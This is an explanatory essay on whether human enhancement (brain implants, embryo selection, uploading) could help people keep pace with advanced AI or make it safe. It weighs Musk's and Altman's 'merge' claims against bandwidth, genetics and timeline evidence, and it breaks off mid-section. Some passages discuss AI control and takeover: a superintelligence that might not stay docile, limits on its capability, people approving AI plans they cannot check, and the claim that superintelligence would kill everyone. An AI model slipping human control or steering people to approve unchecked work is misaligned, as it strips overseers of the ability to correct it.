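# Human enhancement as a response to advanced AI: could it preserve the traits people value, and what could go wrong?

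## What does upgrading humans to match machines mean?

Human enhancement means using technology to raise a human capacity above its normal level rather than to treat an illness. The capacity can be physical, such as lifespan, or mental, such as memory, attention or mood. For a long time, the ethical debate about enhancement was mostly about medicine, sport and parenthood. Some of the best-known people in the technology industry now connect it with AI. They expect superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and suggest that people should change themselves to keep up with it.

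Upgrading humans to match machines may not work, or may not work in time. If it does work, it may cause people to lose their valued traits, meaning the capacities and dispositions, such as consciousness, love, humour, curiosity and kindness, whose loss would make a future worse.

### Enhancement, therapy and tools

The same device can be therapy or enhancement, usually depending on its purpose. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk founded. *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's profile for LIFE magazine, describes how a robot sewed fine electrode-laced threads into Arbaugh's motor cortex. The electrodes read the activity of nearby neurons, and Arbaugh moves a cursor by intending to move it. This is therapy because it restores some of the ability he lost in the accident.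 Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* grants that such results are impressive but objects that Neuralink wants a wider market. The same implant would be an enhancement in a healthy person who just wanted to type faster than fingers allow.

Some interventions are hard to classify as therapy or enhancement. Vaccination gives healthy people a resistance they would otherwise lack, yet most people consider it medicine. Musk has said that implants could also cure the memory loss of old age. Forgetting is normal at 85, so whether that counts as therapy depends on whether "normal" means normal for one's age or for an adult human. These borderline cases matter little here, because the people who want to match machines are aiming far above any human norm.

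The border with ordinary tools matters more. Musk said in an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk* that phones and computers already form a "tertiary layer" on human cognition. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar claim in his 2017 essay *The Merge*, writing that humans and machines had already started to join, since phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. If using such tools counts as enhancement, nearly everyone is enhanced already and there is little left to decide. A better test is whether the added capacity is in the person's own mind or in the device, since a phone leaves its owner's memory and reasoning roughly unchanged and can be put down. By that test, Arbaugh's implant is closer to a computer mouse than to a bigger brain, although Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain". The implant carries out Arbaugh's intentions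 but adds nothing to the thinking behind them.

Merging with AI, in the strict sense, means joining a brain to AI systems so closely that the two work as one mind. Nobody has done this, though some current projects go further than ordinary tools. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that within a couple of years people will mostly talk to AI with their thoughts. In her sketch of a working morning in 2027, a headband picks up neural signals while she looks at a chart. A model turns her vague annoyance at the labels into a written request, and software agents fix the chart. Bashkansky had just joined the company building the headband when she made this forecast. Even if it comes true on schedule, the person and the AI would still think separately and would only communicate faster.

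### The routes

The oldest route is drugs and training, including stimulants, memory aids and study techniques. Nobody expects these to produce a person who could rival a superintelligence.

A brain-computer interface passes signals between a brain and a computer. Some designs, like Neuralink's, need surgery, while others read the brain from outside the skull. So far, implants have mainly let disabled patients control computers and robotic arms. Enhancement would need more, such as signals sent back to the brain that improve what it does.

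Reprogenetics means choosing or editing the genes of future children. Parents using in vitro fertilisation can rank embryos by polygenic score, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many gene variants. Any effects would appear in the next generation, not in adults alive today.

The most radical route is uploading, which means running a mind on a computer as a detailed simulation of a particular brain. In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) listed the attractions: an upload could keep backup copies of itself, travel as information at the speed of light, and live in virtual reality or control a robot body. Uploading presupposes that a mind is a kind of computation, which many philosophers deny.

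### Three aims that people run together

Ask why anyone should take these routes in answer to AI, and the replies differ more than the shared vocabulary suggests.

One aim of enhancement is to let people compete with AI. On this view, people who stay as they are will lose their work, then their influence, then their control of events, and only people who can think at something like the machines' level will keep them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly doubts that people can keep a collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". This is the most demanding of the aims because AI keeps improving, so the enhancements would have to improve at a similar rate for as long as the contest lasted, and in enough people to make a difference.

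Enhancing people to make AI safe is a less demanding goal than enhancing them to keep up with machines indefinitely. A modest number of exceptionally able researchers might be enough, and they would need to solve a hard problem only once. Advocates of this plan talk about human intelligence amplification, which is enhancement aimed at problem-solving ability. The enhanced researchers would have to arrive before a superintelligence did, but they would not have to match it.

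Upgrading can also be about succession, the wish that changed humans, rather than machines, inherit the future. Continuity matters more here than speed or rank. Bostrom imagines someone painlessly killing every living person and putting six billion new and very similar people in their place. He says this would plainly be wrong because human beings are not disposable, and infers that as many existing people as possible should get the chance to change, instead of making way for better successors. A person who accepts that reasoning can't be satisfied by heirs of human origin if the people alive today were simply replaced.

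A plan to enhance humans can achieve one aim while undermining another. People who kept pace with AI by giving up affection and play might win the competition but preserve little of what people value in humanity. If researchers did make AI safe, much of the reason to compete with it would disappear.

### From the intelligence explosion to the merge

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed docile enough to tell them how to control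 it. Most later proposals for upgrading humans in response to AI start from doubt that this condition would hold.

The enthusiasm for enhancement came from transhumanism, a loose movement dating from the 1980s that treats human nature as unfinished and wants to improve it with medicine and technology as well as education and culture. Its goal is to let people become posthuman, which Bostrom later defined as having at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. In *Transhumanist Values*, his motive is exploration. He reasons that chimpanzees cannot grasp what is good about philosophy or human friendship, and that humans may likewise be unable to grasp goods that a more capable mind could enjoy. Superintelligent machines play a small part in the essay, partly as a possible aid to human wisdom, and it does not present enhancement as a way to compete with them.

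Musk tells the ape story with a different moral. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that on August 3, 2014, he tweeted his hope that humans were not merely a "biological boot loader" for machine intelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He told Axios that when one primate became much smarter than the rest, it pushed them into small corners of the world, and that AI could do the same to humans. Neuralink's long-term purpose was therefore a "symbiosis with artificial intelligence" and a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not be the only ones to hold it. Earlier, at the World Government Summit in Dubai, he had said the obstacle was bandwidth. Teslarati's *Elon Musk says human brains need to merge with AI* quotes him as saying that the speed of the connection between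 a brain and its digital counterpart is what counts, "particularly output". People take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly through fingers and speech.

In his essay, Altman argues for merging with AI more to avoid conflict than to increase bandwidth. He reasons that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it is better to have "one team" whose members care about each other. People could create AI and then fade out, or they could work out a successful merge, which he called "probably our best-case scenario". But humans already belong to one species and constantly fight over dominance, so joining two kinds of mind would not by itself make them a team. Altman also defines a merge loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

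### What Musk and Altman say in 2026

Neither man now makes the case quite as he used to. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Musk promised that Neuralink could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities". Yet he no longer seems to expect people to keep up. According to a summary SmokingJoe posted to an internet forum, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he told The Economist in July that he doubted humans would be in control in ten years. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that by October he was saying that humanity, as the bootloader, might succeed by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

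Two months later, in a podcast interview covered by 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), Musk partly retreated from this view and said humans are more than a bootloader. He argued that nobody has yet shown digital superintelligence to be reliable, while humans have a long record of surviving on Earth, so civilisation should keep them as a backup. He still thinks humans may be like a tribe of chimpanzees next to the machines. He recommended having more children and sending people off the planet, neither of which is enhancement.

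Altman has moved towards the language of tools and control. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that AI would give people more capability and agency. On November 30 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men name no first limit and no one to enforce it. Because the limits are relative, making people more capable would allow for more capable AI. Altman said in a statement, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow". That growth could come from implants or from giving ordinary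 people better software, but software would be a much weaker safeguard if it is itself the AI that people are trying to control.

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article in The Nation, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) distrusts the gentler language of Altman's May 1 post, which said that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people" and not to replace them. Torres compares the post with the 2017 essay and a 2016 interview in which Altman said he would love to have his brain uploaded, and concludes that until very recently Altman did not expect humanity to last long in its current form. Torres then asks who would own the computers running uploaded minds and who would get to merge, and answers that the industry's billionaires would never let the masses join them. Torres also argues that a merge would not save humanity even for those it admitted, because uploads would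 have no bodies, would not age, and could swap memories until the boundaries between individuals dissolved, which would make them a new species of "digital posthumans".

The question of ownership is strong, and Musk's talk of democratising intelligence doesn't answer it. The prediction about billionaires rests mainly on their bunkers and gated communities, which are only suggestive evidence. When discussing the new species, Torres treats the most extreme version of the merge as the standard one. Minds that could share memories would not have to share all of them, and a person with an implant still has a body.

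### Alignment and value drift

Alignment means making an agent's goals and conduct fit what people value. The term is mostly used for AI, but an enhanced person is also a powerful agent whose goals might not fit. Altman's essay gives an everyday example of misalignment. Recommendation algorithms optimize very effectively for the goals their makers set, by methods no person fully understands. Those goals were not what Altman wanted from his day, and he found himself addicted to the internet and angrier for it.

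Some people hope that merging humans with AI would solve alignment. A writer who posts as Strad on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that if an AI were part of a person, its motives would be tied to that person's more firmly than programming could tie them. But a more powerful AI might reshape the person instead, and Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone control of it.

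That reshaping would be value drift, a gradual change in what a person or society cares about, away from what they would earlier have endorsed. Such drift can go uncorrected because people don't try to recover what they don't miss. Altman's essay also illustrates this. He writes that he can remember having an attention span, while his friends' young children "don't even know that's something they should miss".

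An upgrade could change what people desire without making their values drift. Bostrom borrows a test from the philosopher David Lewis, under which something is among a person's values exactly when they would want to desire it if they knew it fully and were reasoning at their clearest. A posthuman pleasure that nobody desires today could pass this test, and someone who came to love it would then be discovering what they had valued all along. The test is hard to apply because no present human is fully acquainted with posthuman life, and an upgraded person's report that their new values are better doesn't show whether the upgrade improved their judgment or only changed their tastes.

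### Levels of objection

In a later essay, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom ordered the objections to becoming posthuman by how much each objector concedes. The first is that it can't be done. The second is that it would be too difficult or too costly. The third is that it would be bad for society, even if the difficulty and cost were acceptable. The fourth is that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, whatever their effect on others. The last is that posthuman lives might be splendid but we couldn't benefit from them, perhaps because nobody could change that much and still be the same person.

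Evidence can settle the earlier objections. For example, a trial of a memory implant would count against people who thought it impossible if it succeeded, and against its promoters if it failed. But no trial could show whether a life without grief is better or worse than a life with it. The objection that upgrades would harm society involves both kinds of question, because how many people could afford an upgrade is a forecast, while how much inequality is tolerable is a value judgment. Torres's question about who gets to merge is part of that objection. The charge that uploads would be another species belongs with the doubt that we could benefit. Musk's comparison with chimpanzees is a prediction about how large the gap will be, so it can be checked.

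## Can enhanced humans keep pace with AI?

Drugs and schooling give a baseline for how far people can improve themselves, because healthy people already use both. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) raised test performance by about 0.21 of a standard deviation and modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, by about 0.12. Amphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the gains from the first two drugs would be two or three points, and they fade as the dose wears off. School does better, adding an estimated one to five IQ points per extra year, according to *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018). But the people who might compete with AI, or make it safe, have mostly finished school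 already.

Advocates of strong human intelligence amplification want gains of 30 to 50 points, and for that they look to implants, genes and uploads.

### Implants

When a paralysed person tries to bend a finger, neurons in the motor cortex fire in a pattern characteristic of that movement. A motor implant records the pattern, and software trained on examples turns it into a letter or a cursor movement. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two trial participants who typed by attempting finger movements, after calibrating the system with as few as 30 sentences. A language model then cleaned up the string of letters. One participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong, about as accurate as an able-bodied typist.

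Engineers compare brain implants that control a cursor in bits per second. A bit is one choice between two equally likely options, so someone who picks the correct square out of 1,024 once a second, without mistakes, scores ten. Three patients in a 2017 Stanford study scored 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 with a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several Neuralink participants had passed that range by January 2026, one of them within his first week. Participants had also typed at 40 words a minute, and the company was aiming for 140, the speed of conversation.

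A few people already use speech implants in daily life. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used his implant every day for two years without researchers present, and worked full time. In September 2026 Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, announced that its first participant had used its device to talk with her grandchildren on the phone.

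These results are life-changing, but all of them are therapy. Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 the following January, by Reuters' count. It had more than 30 by late November 2026, when American regulators let it begin LINK, a trial whose results could support an application to sell the implant. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the earlier studies involved people with serious neurological conditions and that the device remains experimental. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for healthy people once the technology has proved consistently safe in patients. It has therefore not yet enhanced any healthy people. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, also discuss such implants as a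 future possibility.

A healthy buyer would also have more to lose than a paralysed one. Musk said in 2024 that only 10 to 15% of the electrodes in Arbaugh's implant were working, and 39% of those in the second recipient's. The deeper surgeons place electrodes, the more they risk damaging tissue, and scarring weakens the signal over the years.

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, plans to reach the whole brain without putting electrodes into it. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes the plan as of January 2026, when the company launched with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. An electrode detects only the neurons near it, and current implants go only a few millimetres deep. Ultrasound reaches many centimetres into the brain and can resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre, but its signal from neurons is weaker than an electrode's. To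 strengthen that signal, Merge would add proteins to the neurons so that their activity changed the ultrasound echo more. Gene therapy would presumably deliver the proteins, but no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.

Alex Blania, another co-founder, says the work "will probably take many years". Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs* reports that the company plans to help patients with an injury or disease before turning to broader uses. The company has published no human data, according to BCI Intel's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, so there are no participant numbers or bit rate to compare with Neuralink's.

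### Ten bits per second

Musk's bandwidth argument works only if fingers and speech are what slow people down. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2025) estimates how much information human behaviour carries per second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so typing carries about ten bits per second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise which of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements they have been given. The arrangement contains 65 bits of information, and the best solvers memorise it in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Video games and memory contests give similar figures, though reading is a few times higher. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second.

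The cube solver is the most important example here because he memorises the cube before he turns it, so his fingers can't be what limits him at that stage. If the limit is in his thinking, a faster connection from the brain to a computer would have no more information to carry. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, a rate that a telephone could handle.

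Neuralink's results fit that prediction so far. Its participants have caught up with mouse users and slightly passed them. The company's target of 140 words a minute also fits. At five characters a word and about one bit a character, that is about 12 bits per second, while 22 words a minute is less than two. Going from 22 to 140 words a minute would give a paralysed person back the pace of ordinary speech, which a healthy person already has.

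Some published rates are much higher. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second, which it says is 10 to 20 times what Neuralink and BrainGate, a long-running academic trial, have shown in people. But Paradromics says the figure comes from pre-clinical tests, the stage before human trials. Those tests measure how much information the hardware can carry, not how quickly a person can decide what to send. Musk predicted in 2024 that implants would beat the existing record by orders of magnitude, and mentioned 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister would be wrong if a participant sustained that rate while deliberately choosing every target.

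Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the continuous control of the body, such as the small corrections that keep someone upright on rough ground. That seems right about brains, but it does little to support Musk's case for implants, because nobody wants an implant to send those corrections to a computer.

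### A slow brain in a fast pair

Even if an implant joined a brain to a powerful AI, the pair would have to wait for the brain at every step that needed it. Computer engineers describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a job can't go any faster, and the rest runs *k* times faster, the whole job runs 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster. If the brain does a twentieth of the work and the machine does the rest a thousand times faster, the pair speeds up by a factor of just under 20. The same AI working alone would do the whole job a thousand times faster, and the more of the work the brain does, the further the pair falls behind.

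Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, derives a similar limit from consent. Kitamura assumes that the processing that makes a decision genuinely a person's own must happen in the brain, and that the flow of information between brain and device can't exceed the brain's processing capacity. On these assumptions, the brain's capacity limits how much a person can authentically agree to, however much capacity the device adds. Once AI passes that limit, the person must either fall behind or let the machine decide.

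Kitamura proposes getting past the ceiling by enlarging the brain with organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells, at some risk to the person's identity. The model simply assumes that the brain's capacity can grow without limit this way, and Kitamura offers no measurement of Φ or of what an organoid would add to it. The argument for the ceiling is more believable because it needs only the premise that people can't consent to what they haven't taken in.

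Steering an AI can take very little information, but the person has to understand the options. Choosing between a thousand plans takes about ten bits, which is a second's work by Zheng and Meister's estimate, and heads of large organisations direct thousands of people with a few sentences a day. People may work with AI this way for some time. But that second doesn't include the time needed to understand the plans. If the AI wrote both the plans and the summaries, the person is approving work they can't check, even with an implant.

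A deeper reply compares a brain-computer interface to the link between the two halves of the brain, rather than to speech or typing. About 200 million nerve fibres join the halves, and the signals between them aren't sentences. A device connected that closely might take part in thinking instead of just responding to commands, and an estimate based on behaviour can't rule this out. It would have to write to the brain as well as read from it, over a large area, in a code that nobody yet understands. Merge Labs' founders say they want something like this. OpenAI, which is providing some of the funding, describes a more modest goal in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which presents brain-computer interfaces as a more direct way "to express intent" and a natural way for anyone to interact with AI.

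Blania's own reason is that he thinks people will need better imagination and understanding if AI is to mean anything to them, and that a device could widen their experience. This has little to do with speed, so the brain's slowness is no objection to it, but widening people's experience is not the same as keeping pace with AI.

### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection starts with ordinary IVF. A clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads the DNA, and the parents see a polygenic score for each embryo. To build the score, researchers compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or years of schooling, and estimate the tiny effect of each of many genetic variants.

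The expected gain follows from three quantities. The first is R², the share of the differences in IQ between people that the score accounts for. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the predicted IQs in a population have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Siblings vary less than strangers, because they draw on the same two parents. If parents pair up at random, half of the genetic variance lies between families and half within them, which makes the spread among siblings 15 × √(R²/2). The last quantity is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve tends to lie above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The expected gain is then:

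best of *n* × 15 × √(R²/2)

With an R² of 0.10, the spread among siblings is 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos then gains 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 points, over picking one at random. The gain grows slowly with the number of embryos, because each extra one is less likely to beat the best so far.

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.16 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
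| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 24.3 |

*Expected gain in IQ points, before any loss of accuracy within families.*

*Gene discovery and polygenic prediction from a genome-wide association study of educational attainment* (Lee et al., 2018) reported polygenic scores with an R² of 0.07 to 0.10 for performance on cognitive tests. Herasight, an American firm that sells embryo scores, put the R² of its own score at about 0.16 in 2025. *US startup charging couples to 'screen embryos for IQ'* (The Guardian, 2024) reported that another firm, Heliospect Genomics, was promising customers a gain of more than six IQ points. The table shows that this is plausible, since selecting from ten embryos with an R² of 0.16 would give that gain.

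However, a score that predicts IQ well across a population predicts it less well among siblings. Some variants predict high IQ because they are common in families with educated parents and quiet homes. Siblings share a home whichever variants they inherit, so this association doesn't help predict differences between them. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam et al., 2019) found that scores for cognitive traits predicted differences between families about 60% more strongly than differences within them. Parents choosing among embryos need to predict differences within a family. If the effect shrinks in that proportion, the 5 points in the worked example become about 3. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated roughly 2.5 points, using weaker scores. A company can avoid some of this loss by testing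 its score on siblings, and customers ought to ask for the result of that test.

Embryo selection would raise IQ by less in real clinics, because many couples don't get ten viable embryos, particularly if the mother is over 40, and the best-scoring embryo may not implant. A gain of a few IQ points is real on average, but children vary so much anyway that parents couldn't tell from their own child whether selection had worked. Even selecting from a thousand embryos, using a genetic score far better than any on sale, would add less than 30 points.

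### Many generations in a dish

Gains above 30 points require more than one round of selection. In-vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells by way of stem cells, would remove the shortage of eggs and allow iterated selection. A laboratory would make embryos, pick the best, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, cross those, and repeat the process. Each cycle would replace a human generation without anyone being born in between.

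*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Carl Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates the possible IQ gains. It assumes a spread among siblings of 7.5 points, which matches the last column of the table (R² of 0.50). Choosing the best of ten embryos gives 11.5 points in one round, up to 65 over five rounds, and up to 130 over ten. These are upper limits because selection reduces the genetic variation available to later rounds. Some enthusiasts talk of IQs of 300.

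Hikabe and colleagues made mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory and bred healthy pups from them (*Reconstitution in vitro of the entire cycle of the mouse female germ line*, 2016). Human cells have proved harder. In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs by putting skin-cell nuclei into donated eggs. About 9% grew into early embryos after fertilisation, all with abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up a donor egg for each new one, so it doesn't solve the shortage of eggs. Making millions of enhanced children would also need artificial wombs, which don't exist for humans. Gene editing could reduce the rounds of selection needed, but only if editors could reliably change very many places in one genome. Money might be the smaller obstacle. At $100,000 a child, roughly what IVF with a surrogate costs today, a trillion dollars would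 pay for ten million children.

The calculation for ten rounds also assumes that effects measured in ordinary people keep adding up far beyond the ordinary range. Livestock breeding gives some support for this, since it shows that selection can take a population outside its old range. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof et al., 2014) compared old and new strains of chicken raised side by side and found that growth had increased by more than 400%. But modern meat chickens are prone to leg and heart trouble, because breeders selected for growth and the rest of the body has to support it. Breeders could also weigh real chickens in every generation, while iterated selection would rely on predictions alone, with no one to test until the end.

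Those predictions would get worse with each round. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves and simply sit near one that does. Every round of recombination separates some of these pairs, so the score gradually becomes less accurate. Variants may also interact in combinations that no living person has, so no survey could detect those effects. IQ scores also lose their meaning at the extremes, because test designers define IQ by a person's rank among others. On a bell curve, an IQ of 200 is rarer than one person in 70 billion. With about eight billion people alive, no one can calibrate a test at that level, let alone at 300. Selection might well produce people as able as the best scientists in history, but the IQ of 300 comes from a formula and doesn't correspond to any known ability.

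### Uploading

An upload, a computer simulation of a person's brain, could run faster than a biological brain on a fast enough computer, and its owners could copy it. To make one, engineers would have to scan a brain finely enough to trace its connections, work out how each part behaves, and simulate the whole brain.

Scanning has advanced furthest. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, after recording activity from about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*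 (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024) reports that a single cubic millimetre of human cortex took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take well over a zettabyte (a million petabytes). These methods also require slicing dead tissue, so the original brain doesn't survive. Whether the upload would be the same person is a separate problem.

A brain's wiring diagram isn't enough to produce a working mind. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986, but they couldn't predict the worm's behavior from the map alone, because it leaves out how strong the connections are and which chemicals pass between cells. Work on the fly has been more encouraging. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a model that applies the same simple rule to every neuron in the fly's wiring diagram. It correctly predicted which neurons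 take part in feeding and grooming, but it didn't learn and had no memories to preserve, and a human upload would be pointless without both.

Uploading is the one form of enhancement that might keep pace with advanced AI, but it is also one of the least likely to arrive before it. Anyone who understood brains well enough to simulate a particular person would probably understand them well enough to build a brain-like AI that isn't a copy of anyone, which is easier because it doesn't have to reproduce anyone's memories.

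### Comparing the clocks

One rough estimate from late 2025 is that iterated selection will take 15 to 30 years to be ready for wide use, and that the children will then need at least 20 more to grow up and start contributing. They would also need time to solve anything, so the benefits would be 40 to 50 years away if everything goes well.

AI developers are working to much shorter timelines. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated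 AI researcher by March 2028, when a child conceived this month from the best available embryo would be about six months old.

Companies miss targets, and METR's figure covers tasks with clear instructions, where AI does best. But the comparison holds even with long delays. If OpenAI were ten years late, the child would still be in primary school. Selected children would also be enhanced only once, at conception, while AI kept improving every year. Implants could help adults who are alive now, but they are also slow to develop. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that the LINK trial will follow participants for 24 months after surgery. Complete results are very unlikely before 2029, and they would be about helping people with ALS, not enhancing healthy adults.

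AI might also speed up the science. Better models could find the variants, design the editing tools and shorten the 15 to 30 years of research, perhaps by a lot, but they couldn't do much about the 20 years children take to grow up. If enhancement has to wait for AI that is better at biology than biologists, it will arrive after the AI it was meant to keep pace with.

People who work on reprogenetics reply that nobody should be so sure when AI will arrive. Suppose superintelligence has a 5% chance of appearing each year, given that it hasn't appeared yet. A plan that takes 50 years has a 7.7% chance of finishing first (0.95⁵⁰), and one that takes 40 years has a 12.9% chance. Finishing a decade sooner therefore adds about five percentage points, which is a great deal if human survival depends on it. At 10% a year, the gain is still about one point. They add that the field is tiny, so one more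 person or million dollars would accomplish more there than in AI safety.

The calculation is correct but depends heavily on the yearly probability. At 20% a year, the chance of having 40 years is about one in 7,500, and hurrying gains almost nothing. Some defenders of long timelines also argue that AI will hardly speed up the research that matters, because coding was never what limited it. METR's finding is evidence against this, at least for the kinds of progress METR could measure.

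Defenders also doubt that working on adults would be quicker. Geneticists can learn from the millions of people whose genomes and test results they already have. Someone trying to make an adult brain smarter has to invent a procedure, find a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for one data point. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility of childhood, and each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes may take several years. These are good reasons to expect adult enhancement to be slow, but they don't make enhancing children any faster.

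Their better argument applies if governments pause the development of more powerful AI. Governments would then need a use for the extra time, and a generation of more capable people is one of the few proposals that gets better the longer the pause lasts. Finishing the biology a year sooner would help as much as extending the pause by a year. On the estimate above, the pause would have to last until the late 2060s.

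## Would smarter humans make AI safer?

Even if governments paused the race to superintelligence for forty years, defenders of human intelligence amplification would still have to show that a generation of more able people would use the time to make AI safe rather than build dangerous AI sooner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case for such a plan. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, explains why they think enhanced researchers might do better.

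### Knowing when a solution works

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible, but that people are nowhere near solving it and, worse, can't reliably tell a solution from something that merely feels like one at their present level of ability. Alchemists were sure they were close to turning lead into gold, which takes nuclear physics. Knowing how to do it should feel different from being excited about a recipe, but they kept confusing the two. Humanity survived the alchemists' mistakes, but it might not survive if a team wrongly believed it had aligned a superintelligence.

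The plan therefore depends most on enhanced researchers being well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The two authors point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before satellite clocks could have given physicists decisive evidence for it. People "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and correct for it. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would no longer expect a clever idea to work when it wouldn't.

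Einstein is an awkward example because he was far more able than most of his colleagues but not obviously better at knowing when he was wrong. In 1913 he published the wrong equations for his theory of gravity, and he defended them for two years with an argument that the kind of equations he eventually needed couldn't work. Later he spent some thirty years on a unified field theory that never succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this is why they want people beyond Einstein, but it isn't clear that another step or two in ability would bring the calibration they want. They also don't say how big a step is, and IQ scores stop meaning much well before that level.

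Yudkowsky and Soares say the proposal is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028". They think the arms race has to stop first, and that a large number of enhanced researchers would then need years or decades. Even if a medical breakthrough produced people well past Einstein's level early, they think those people would probably fail under the pressure of an arms race. They consider enhancement the most promising of several options, but are very uncertain whether it would work. They also assume that enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives, and that good institutions could stop them from seizing power.

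### More ideas and less motive

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for faster work on reprogenetics, asks whether human intelligence amplification would raise or lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. He focuses on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

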